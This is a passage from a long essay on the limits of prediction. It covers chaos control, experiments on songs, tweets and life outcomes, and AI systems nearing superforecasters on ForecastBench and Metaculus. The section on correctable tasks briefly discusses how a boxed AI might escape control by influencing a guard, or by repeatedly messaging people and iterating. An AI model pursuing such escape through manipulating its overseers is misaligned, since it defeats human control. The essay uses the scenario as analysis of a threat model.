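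Controlling more complicated systems does require forecasts, but only short ones. Lorenz's three equations from 1963 describe a system whose path is shaped like a butterfly. It circles in one wing for a while, then switches unpredictably to the other. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep a simulated version in one wing. Their controller received only noisy measurements of the system's state, about nine times per orbit, and ran three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any forecast showed a switch, the controller used the difference between it and a forecast without one to choose its nudges.

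Nudges of about 3 percent of the typical measurement error were enough to keep the system in its wing. In one run, the controller did this for 8,000 time steps, or about 107 orbits, with forecasts only four orbits long. Forecasts shorter than 2.5 orbits rarely worked, probably because a switch between wings takes about 2.3 orbits to develop. Random nudges didn't work either, so the controller had to push in the right direction.

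Small corrections can also work against larger disturbances. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), corrections of at most 0.055 kept a version of Lorenz's system out of an unwanted state despite random disturbances of up to 0.080. The controller only kept the system within a set of positions from which the next disturbance couldn't push it beyond recovery, without trying to cancel every disturbance.

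### Steering the weather

The same sensitivity that ruins weather forecasts might therefore let people change the weather with small interventions. From 1962 to 1981, Project STORMFURY tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds with silver iodide, without any confirmed effect. Recent work uses forecasts to decide where and when to intervene, so far only in simulations. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, avoided extreme events in a larger toy model of the atmosphere, even though their controller observed only part of it. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a machine-learning controller brought an eight-variable version of that model back close to its usual behavior after its driving force changed.

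*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to control a tropical cyclone in a realistic weather model. Every hour for 72 simulated hours, a controller updated 100 forecasts of the storm, looked one hour ahead, and chose where to remove water vapor from the lowest layer of air. The goal was to weaken the storm by raising the pressure at its center from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The storm weakened in five of six experiments, but not in the one that allowed only the smallest interventions.

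The most effective places were about 250 km from the center, next to the strongest thunderstorms. The controller found them without built-in knowledge of how cyclones work. It might need to treat less than 1,000 square kilometers at any one time, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean estimated that around 100,000 would be necessary.

That is still far from a practical method. The controller removed as much moisture from the treated areas as a 25 to 50 percent cut in evaporation from the sea would, and those areas moved from hour to hour. Its forecasts also came from the same model as the "real" storm, an advantage no real controller would have. Sawada and colleagues say their results don't show that practical control is feasible.

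A later paper finds a more basic obstacle. Nobody can act on the whole atmosphere, so a weather controller would work in one region while errors kept growing everywhere else and flowing in. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, estimates how long such a controller could keep its region close to a chosen course:

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln[(γ + λ)·E_in / (b·E_out)]

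Here λ is the rate at which errors grow outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller removes them inside, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. E_in and E_out are the starting differences between the actual and the desired weather, inside and outside the region.

As with the prediction horizon, making an already strong controller ten times stronger adds only a fixed amount of time. Sawada checked this in 100 pairs of simulations of a standard chaotic equation. The system followed the chosen course when strong enough controls covered the whole area, but only briefly when equally strong and equally dense controls covered one small patch.

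Sawada advises choosing goals that differ from the natural weather only inside the region, and switching to a new goal when the old one can no longer be reached. Reducing a city's rain this afternoon is much easier than controlling its weather for the year.

### When long-range forecasts lose their value

The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) argue in *Prediction* that a planner who can still adjust when a distant event gets close may be able to rely on a short-range forecast. Governments and companies often want long-range forecasts because the distant future is uncertain, but on this argument uncertainty alone doesn't mean they need them.

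In the model, a planner chooses a number in each period, such as the size of a factory's output. The best choice keeps changing, and the planner loses more the further its choice is from the best one. Changing course also costs money, in proportion to the square of the change. One jump of two units therefore costs twice as much as two steps of one unit each, which makes early warnings valuable. In every period, the planner receives new forecasts for all future periods.

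Millner and Heyen's 2018 draft examines which forecasts matter most by giving the planner a fixed total amount of accuracy to divide among near and distant periods. When changes cost nothing, the planner puts all of it into the forecast for the next period, because an accurate short-range forecast can then fully replace a long-range one. When changes are expensive, the planner still puts most of the accuracy into the next few periods and very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead. This holds even if changes cost so much that the planner follows less than a tenth of the variation in the best choice. A simpler analysis that ignores later updates can make forecasts appear more valuable the further ahead they reach.

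The draft also states limits of its model that matter for disputes about AI. The planner's surroundings change on their own and don't react to the planner, so the model suits a small firm better than an actor powerful enough to change the world around it. Every mistake causes a finite loss, and the planner always gets another turn. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the farmer as the contrasting case. A farmer who plants the wrong crop can't change it two months later, so the forecast has to be right at planting time.

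### Where feedback fails

A skeptic can accept all of this and reply that feedback works only under demanding conditions. The controller needs continuous access to the system, because the system becomes chaotic again when the corrections stop. It also needs timely measurements and enough power to make the corrections.

The limit on power can be sharp. In the fivefold example, suppose the strongest available push can move the pinball by 4 mm at the next bounce. If the ball is 0.9 mm off course now, it would be 4.5 mm off at the next bounce, and the push reduces that to 0.5 mm. If it is 1.1 mm off now, it would be 5.5 mm off, and the push leaves 1.5 mm, which is worse than before. Once the error exceeds 1 mm, the controller cannot bring the ball back, however well it understands what is happening.

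Other people can also resist control. Heninger guesses that pinball designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring back the chaos that experts had learned to avoid. Human opponents can change the rules, cut off access or make corrections faster than the first controller does. If somebody notices a small nudge and reverses it, it may never grow into the large effect it would have had with nobody else acting on the system.

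Opponents can also act at random. No predictor can expect to win more than a third of the throws against someone who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die. But randomizing protects a player only if the opponent has to commit before seeing the throw. Branwen points to a robot hand from the Ishikawa laboratory in Tokyo that wins without trying to predict. It watches the human hand through a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape in time.

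Some decisions happen only once and can't be corrected afterward. Practice can help if it resembles the real event, as it does when golfers learn to putt. But an error that practice didn't reveal may show up only when it is too late to fix.

Real tasks differ widely in how much correction they allow:

| Task | Can someone correct on the way? |
|---|---|
| Containing a fusion plasma | Yes. Sensors and magnets react before the plasma escapes |
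| Running a mass email fraud | Yes. The swindler can drop any wording that gets no replies |
| Preparing a town for a changing climate | Mostly. Planners can revise a budget every year, but can't easily move a sea wall |
| Weakening a hurricane | Only in simulations. Nobody can yet push hard enough in the right places |
| Choosing a crop | Not until next season |
| Getting one guard to open one door with a remark made a week earlier | No |

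The same goal can put someone in the golfer's position or the driver's, depending on how they pursue it. Engineers on Earth can't steer a spacecraft through its landing on Mars, because the descent takes about seven minutes and a radio signal can take longer than that to arrive, so they put the controller on board. The boxed AI in AI Impacts' story is in the golfer's position because it has to set off a long chain of events with a single remark. An AI that can send messages all day, read the answers and try again is closer to the driver's position, and the first premise of the skeptical argument is much weaker for such an AI.

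## How predictable people and societies are

A scammer who emails a million people can revise the message as replies come in, but has to write the first version by guessing how people will react. Social scientists have spent two decades measuring how well human behavior can be predicted, and their best forecasts of hit songs and of how individual lives turn out have mostly been poor. Outcomes may depend so much on chance that nobody could do much better, or the forecasters may have lacked facts that a better observer would have collected.

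### Eight histories of the same songs

Music industry experts regularly fail to predict hits. It is hard to tell whether they judge songs badly or hits are partly luck, because each song gets only one chance. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, gave the same songs several chances at once. Their website let 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

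The visitors who saw no download counts provided a measure of each song's quality. In the eight worlds, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, which made the crowd's earlier choices easier to see. The gap between hits and flops widened, and it became harder to predict which songs would be hits.

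Salganik, Dodds and Watts call this unpredictability "inherent to the process" because the songs were the same in every world and the groups of listeners were indistinguishable. They conclude that no amount of skill or information could remove it. That goes a little too far, because the worlds differed in who arrived when, and a forecaster who knew every visitor's taste and arrival time might have predicted some of what followed. But nobody can know these things before a song comes out, so a record company can use good judgment to avoid the worst songs and after that depends largely on luck.

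### A ceiling for Twitter

Many studies score forecasts with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's average squared error to that of a baseline that always predicts the average outcome. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than the baseline scores 0. R² can make a forecast look better than it is. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than the baseline's.

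In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a post containing a link. They used 852 million such posts from February 2015, building their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last. The forecasts used only information available before each post went out. Forecasts that also use a post's early spread are much more accurate, but they don't show how to write a successful post.

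Facts about the content hardly improved the predictions. R² stayed below 0.05 even with data on how earlier posts of the same link had done. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought R² close to 0.2. Adding how often people had shared that user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data, and all the other information combined added almost nothing.

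To find out how much of the remaining error was luck, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of seven million users in which a post spreads like an infection, and each follower has a fixed chance of catching it. They started the same post from the same user 1,000 times and measured how much the results varied. If all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew exactly how infectious they were and which user had started each one could reach an R² of at most 0.93. If infectiousness varied by 15 percent from post to post, that maximum fell to 0.60, probably because the most infectious posts spread furthest and their results vary most.

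Small gaps in knowledge also make predictions much less accurate. In one version of the simulation, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness rose from 20 to 30 percent.

These ceilings depend on treating each follower's decision as random. The simulated forecaster knows everything about the post and its sender but nothing about the followers' tastes. Someone who knew that a film star with ten million fans loves pandas and checks her phone at noon could predict the success of a panda video better than the simulation allows. The 0.60 is therefore a limit for forecasters who know only the post and its sender, and one who also knew the followers individually might exceed it.

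### Twelve thousand facts about each family

Given enough facts about a child, their school grades might be easier to predict than the success of a post, which depends on many strangers. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used the study to set up a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

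Contestants received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families. These covered the child's life from birth to age nine and came from tests, home visits and interviews with parents, teachers and the children. For half of the families, contestants also learned six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organizers withheld.

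None of the 160 teams predicted the outcomes well. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model with only four facts did nearly as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. The facts were the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure, at age nine, of the outcome or something close to it.

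The teams used very different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Combining the forecasts didn't help much. All the teams went wrong on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as a child with very high or very low grades.

### What the forecasts missed

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They chose many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the winning model predicted.

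Their analysis starts with a group of children whose recorded facts are all identical. A model has to give every child in the group the same forecast. It can be wrong because the children nevertheless end up with different grades, or because the forecast misses the group's true average. The two errors add up:

average squared error = average spread of outcomes within groups + average squared gap between forecasts and true group averages

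Lundberg and colleagues call the spread within groups "irreducible", meaning that no better method could reduce it using the same facts. New facts might still separate the children who do well from those who do badly.

The interviews turned up several such facts. Grades ran from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the names are pseudonyms.

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the interview revealed |
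|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbor, her grandparents and an aunt gave her the stability her mother could not |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, which the survey recorded only as "not very close" |

The contestants couldn't have known about Charles's basement, because he moved there after the last survey. The study could have included questions about Lola's relatives and more answer choices for Hennessey. But the interviews didn't reveal a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts overall.

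Adding many more questions can reduce the spread within groups, but it can also make each group's average harder to learn. A model that uses 1,000 facts and the interaction between each pair of them has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the contestants had data on 2,121 children to learn from.

The interviews may also make the missing facts look more useful than they are. Her father's death seems to explain why a girl called Bella did badly at school afterwards, but some children lose a parent and keep their grades up, so a forecaster who knew about the death could still have been wrong.

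### AI and individual lives

Later researchers have used much larger datasets and newer methods. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used government records on about six million people, while others used detailed surveys with known outcomes for only 1,382 people. The contest scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model picks most of the people who have a child and few who don't.

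The best model using government records scored 0.59 and the best using surveys scored 0.76. The two scores are hard to compare because births were more common in the survey group. But the survey model was also more accurate when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people, even though it was trained on 987 people and the records model on four million. Much of the difference comes from a survey question about whether people intended to have a child, and when. A simple model using only that information scored 0.64, and most of the contestants' survey models did no better.

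Two teams working with government records in the contest used a language model and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Both scored 0.57, just below the winner, which used decision trees, an older method. The contest took place in 2024, so it didn't test the language models of 2026.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best possible score by simulating people who all acted on their intentions, leaving to chance only how quickly couples conceived, whether pregnancies lasted and whether contraception failed. Even with full knowledge of everyone's age, partner and intentions, the best possible score for the survey group was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Chance in conception therefore limits prediction, but the best models still scored well below that limit. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since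 people change their minds, lose jobs and separate.

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) had more success with a language model. They turned the lives of about 65,000 people in Germany into text, with an entry for each event, such as a school certificate, a new job, a marriage or an illness, and trained the model to continue the text. It predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best older method. It got both the type and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent.

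Most of the improvement was therefore in timing. Some of these predictions are also easy, because someone who starts military service, for example, almost always leaves it later. When Liu and colleagues told the model which event would happen and asked when, its answer was off by 4.2 years on average.

Neither study repeats the Fragile Families task, so they don't show whether the best language models of 2026 would beat an R² of 0.2 on it. They show modest progress in predicting individual lives, and the Dutch result suggests that asking people the right question can matter more than a newer model or millions of records.

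### AI and the results of experiments

AI has made clearer progress in predicting how people react on average. In a typical social experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, treat the groups differently, and compare the average results. The difference between those averages is called the treatment effect.

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to simulate how Americans would answer in 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 predicted 469 treatment effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did. It was good at telling stronger treatments from weaker ones but bad at estimating the size of their effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, and that combining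 them with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

GPT-4 also did worse when one factor changed the effect of another. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of these interactions, according to figures in *The AI interviewer*.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models on economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models predicted the results from plans that economists had registered before their experiments. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 effects reported in 21 papers. Half of its predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ on the outcome.

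Astra's average squared error was 0.0213. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave an error of 0.0348, so Astra's R² is 1 − 0.0213/0.0348, or about 0.39. GPT-5.1, an older model, has an R² of 0.14 on the same questions. Part of Astra's error comes from noise in the experiments, which test a limited number of people. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's R² rises to about 0.55.

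Astra also exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4 had. When it predicted an effect one unit larger, the real effect was on average 0.86 units larger. But Vivalt compared the models against simple averages, so the results don't show how far AI is ahead of human experts.

The tasks in these studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the range of scores is wide:

| What the forecast was about | Best R² | Source |
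|---|---|---|
| A family's eviction, a parent's layoff and two other outcomes | About 0.05 | Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues |
| One child's grades six years later | 0.19 | Lundberg and colleagues |
| The spread of one Twitter post | 0.48 | Martin and colleagues |
| The average effect of a treatment in an economic experiment | 0.39, or about 0.55 without the noise | Calculated from Vivalt |

### Predictable averages, unpredictable people

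An earlier study of Twitter, which Martin and colleagues cite, used a model that predicted almost exactly how well posts of a given kind would do on average but was often wrong about individual posts. Its R² was only 0.34 for single posts, and 0.98 when the researchers compared average predictions with average results.

The swindler with a million addresses benefits from the same effect. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of replying, independently of the others. The expected number of replies is 1,000, and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), or about 32, where n is the number of recipients and p is the chance of a reply. The swindler can expect between about 940 and 1,060 replies, even if chaos in the brain makes each person's decision unpredictable.

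This works only if people decide independently. If a newspaper warns its readers about the fraud, many of them will delete the email for the same reason, and their decisions will no longer cancel out. If any two recipients' decisions have a correlation of r, the variance for n recipients grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. A correlation of just 0.0001 raises the standard deviation from 32 to about 318.

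In the music experiment, visitors who saw download counts reacted to one another's choices. A few early downloads could attract more, so even download totals across thousands of people differed from world to world. Large numbers make a crowd predictable when its members act separately, but much less so when they copy one another. Elections, bank runs and revolutions all involve some copying, so a method that predicts survey experiments accurately won't necessarily predict these events as well.

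### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also react to forecasts. If a health agency predicts that hospitals will run out of beds in three weeks, a city may close its schools, and the shortage may never happen. The forecast then looks wrong even though it was correct about what would have happened without it. A forecast can also cause what it predicts. A rumor that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail.

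A forecaster who understands how people will react to a forecast can sometimes allow for it. Suppose the delay at a bridge will be 40 minutes if no forecast is announced, and each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the actual delay by a minute. Announcing a 40-minute delay eliminates the delay, which makes the forecast wrong. If the forecaster announces 20 minutes instead, the delay falls to 20 minutes, as predicted.

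But suppose drivers ignore any forecast of up to 15 minutes, and all stay away if the forecast is higher. Announcing 15 minutes or less leads to a 40-minute delay, and announcing more leads to no delay, so no announcement can be right, however intelligent the forecaster. Someone who knows how the drivers behave can still predict the delay perfectly if they keep the prediction private.

Traders can't use a forecast without affecting what they forecast. If a share rises from $100 to $102 every Friday, traders will buy it on Thursday. Their purchases push up Thursday's price until the remaining gain hardly covers the cost of trading, and the pattern disappears. Martin and colleagues mention a claim that moods on Twitter could predict share prices, which led to a Twitter-based hedge fund. Critics later disputed some of the bolder claims of that period, but even if the pattern was real, the fund's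 trades would have weakened it.

Share prices are therefore hard to predict partly because so many skilled people try to predict them. Intelligence can still help in markets, because a trader with better information or a better model can profit until others catch up, like the machine that sees the market five seconds ahead of its rivals. Once every trader has the same forecaster, most of the advantage disappears.

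### Low ceilings or missing facts

All the Fragile Families teams had the same data, so the similar failures of their many methods don't prove that there is a low limit on how well people's lives can be predicted. The teams would have failed on the same families whether the outcomes depended on luck or the data lacked an important fact.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome unpredictable on such evidence. Forecasters can go wrong because they lack facts, measure them badly or use the wrong model, and all these errors can shrink with time. Only the error that remains after that is true chance. Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know how accurate predictions could become, since nobody can know that they have removed every other error. Nobody can assume that predictions could become very accurate, either, because the missing facts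 may not exist or may be impossible to collect.

There is some direct evidence that better observation improves predictions. The question about intentions improved the Dutch forecasts more than millions of government records did. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes another study, in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used each interview to build a language-model copy of the person. The copies reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Opinions are easier to learn from an interview than future grades or births. Still, an AI with access to someone's messages and medical records would know a great deal that the Fragile Families interviewers never asked about.

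The case for a low ceiling on predictability is stronger when the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. Someone who knows everything about a couple's plans still can't tell which month they will conceive, and nobody who judges a song before its release can know who will hear it first. Predicting such events would take vastly more detailed knowledge, and the earlier the forecast, the more of them it depends on.

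The low accuracy possible in early forecasts matters less to someone who can keep watching. Charles's mother didn't need to foresee his move to the basement to realize what was happening and put a stop to it, and his grades recovered.

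## How much skill adds in forecasting world events, and where AI stands

An election or a ceasefire happens only once, so nobody can run it eight times to see how often each result comes up, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts did with songs. A correct forecast may therefore reflect skill or luck. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others have addressed this problem by collecting many probability forecasts and scoring them once the outcomes are known.

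### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose that the central bank cuts interest rates this month and the government doesn't fall. Three people had made forecasts:

| Forecaster | Rate cut (happened) | Government falls (didn't happen) | Brier score |
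|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70%: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 20%: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.065 |
| Bold | 95%: 0.0025 | 60%: 0.36 | 0.181 |
| Undecided | 50%: 0.25 | 50%: 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bold forecaster was closest on the rate cut but lost far more on the government question. Two questions are too few to show who is better, because a different result in parliament would have swapped first and second place.

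Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't score 0. Let q be the best probability anyone could give an event with all the information obtainable at the time. A forecaster who says p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Skill can reduce only the first term. The second term is irreducible error, which is 0.21 when q is 70 percent.

### What Tetlock found

Tetlock started collecting predictions after noticing that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* did barely better than random guessing. Their accuracy also fell as they predicted further ahead, and was close to chance at about five years.

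Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events, most of them less than a year away. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner call the most accurate 2 percent superforecasters and report that about 70 percent of them stayed in the top 2 percent the following year. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2 percent would have stayed there.

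Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. So on questions of this kind, skill can roughly triple how far ahead people can forecast with a given accuracy.

Expertise in a subject seems to improve forecasts less than one might expect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

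Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to work on questions that are neither trivial, such as whether the sun will rise, nor hopeless, such as who will be president of France in 2060. Experts and novices score alike on both kinds, so a tie between an AI and a human means little unless the test used questions on which skill could improve the score.

### Level on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, and half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

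The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still beat every model in October 2025. By July 2026, the institute had reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, trailed the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, it would fall at least that far behind by chance 41 percent of the time. On market questions alone, it was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

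Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

Harford gives the scores as they stood in the fall:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench index |
|---|---|
| Always says 50 percent | 50 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |
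| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Someone could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to everything that happened and a 31.1 percent chance to everything that didn't. Harford calls that score a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience.

The index doesn't measure how much closer to a perfect score more skill could bring forecasters. The superforecasters' score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. If every question had a true chance of 89 or 11 percent, a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would do no better, so superforecasters would already be at the limit. But if better information would have made most of the outcomes nearly certain, superforecasters are still far from that limit.

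### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus compares human forecasters with AI systems, or bots, more directly. It selects ten professional forecasters for their track records and has them answer the same questions as the bots during the same months. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus groups the professionals into one team and ten bots into another, choosing the bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer.

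On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of b/h, where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to what actually happened. A score of zero is a tie. Suppose the professionals gave an event an 80 percent chance and it happened. The bots would score about −20 if they had said 65.5 percent and about −0.26 if they had said 79.8 percent.

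| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals in the first year, but then nearly caught up. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 1), Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 percent of the time.

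A p-value that high doesn't prove the teams are equal. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points for the spring result, which is based on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64 percent of those questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won.

The best individual people are still ahead of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots doesn't close the gap. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, presumably because the weaker bots pulled the average forecast away from the best bots' forecasts.

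Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). By August 20, bots held five of the top ten places. In mid-September, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

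With fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in the spring were in the top ten again halfway through the summer. The Cup shows that bots belong among the leaders, but the team results are better evidence of how bots and people compare.

### What the critics say

The most persistent critic of the ForecastBench results is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. It has a financial interest in people staying ahead of AI, but its objections are specific enough to check.

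Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that AI systems are being compared with "a frozen human baseline". The superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions once, in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty using a method it admits becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams outperformed individuals in Tetlock's tournament. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment says that about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas even its most basic paid projects use at least 16.

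These criticisms of ForecastBench are fair but don't apply to Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season and the professionals are scored as a team. In July, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh, and cited Metaculus's report that professionals had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". Most of that margin was gone in the 2026 results that Metaculus published in September and December.

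The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. It had apparently not published any results by early December.

Good Judgment also complains that the questions favor machines. Dataset questions reward looking up long records and calculating how often something has happened, which language models do quickly and well. Market questions are supposed to need more judgment, but they include questions such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus has other kinds too, and its spring results partly fit the complaint. The bots beat the professionals on numerical questions but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. With only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

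### Copying the market

A more serious problem is that ForecastBench gives contestants a crowd forecast, usually a market price, for each market question. Contestants can easily score well by repeating this forecast. GPT-4.5 repeated the exact figure on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (2026), by a pseudonymous analyst called Dominus, calculates how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. The institute had run its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on the index, barely better than always answering 50 percent. With it, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by simply repeating the price.

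Dominus then tested 527 ForecastBench entries, including the superforecasters, against the market. As of August 2026, 442 had done significantly worse. With this many entries, a few will seem to beat the market by luck, but none had done significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

Without the correction, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market. Dominus thinks these two results deserve attention because other people had singled out both the system and the superforecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the human benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for scoring well on a set of questions that must include many of the same ones.

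The test is also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus writes that contestants failed to beat the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. Someone who improved slightly on the older price could still lose to the newer one. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 69 beat the older price, though that count doesn't account for luck.

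Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. Tetlock and Gardner would call most of these trivial, and even a brilliant forecaster could improve little on the price. The market half of the benchmark is therefore a weak test of whether anyone can forecast better than the crowd.

The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90 percent. The superforecasters were right, but one decision can't show that they are better calibrated, because a 90 percent forecast also meant that a cut was likely.

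### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting, particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools. At the time, professionals were beating bots easily.

The prediction has held so far, since the result was effectively a tie, with the professional team finishing the summer a fraction ahead. Top human forecasters already use AI to find information, but the prediction's wording allows this, at least if a language model counts as a simple tool.

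Their reason for the prediction, that people are already near the limit, is harder to assess. If they are right, AI should catch up with the best human forecasters and then stop improving. But an AI that would eventually far surpass those forecasters would also have to match them at some point, and a single season's results would look the same in either case.

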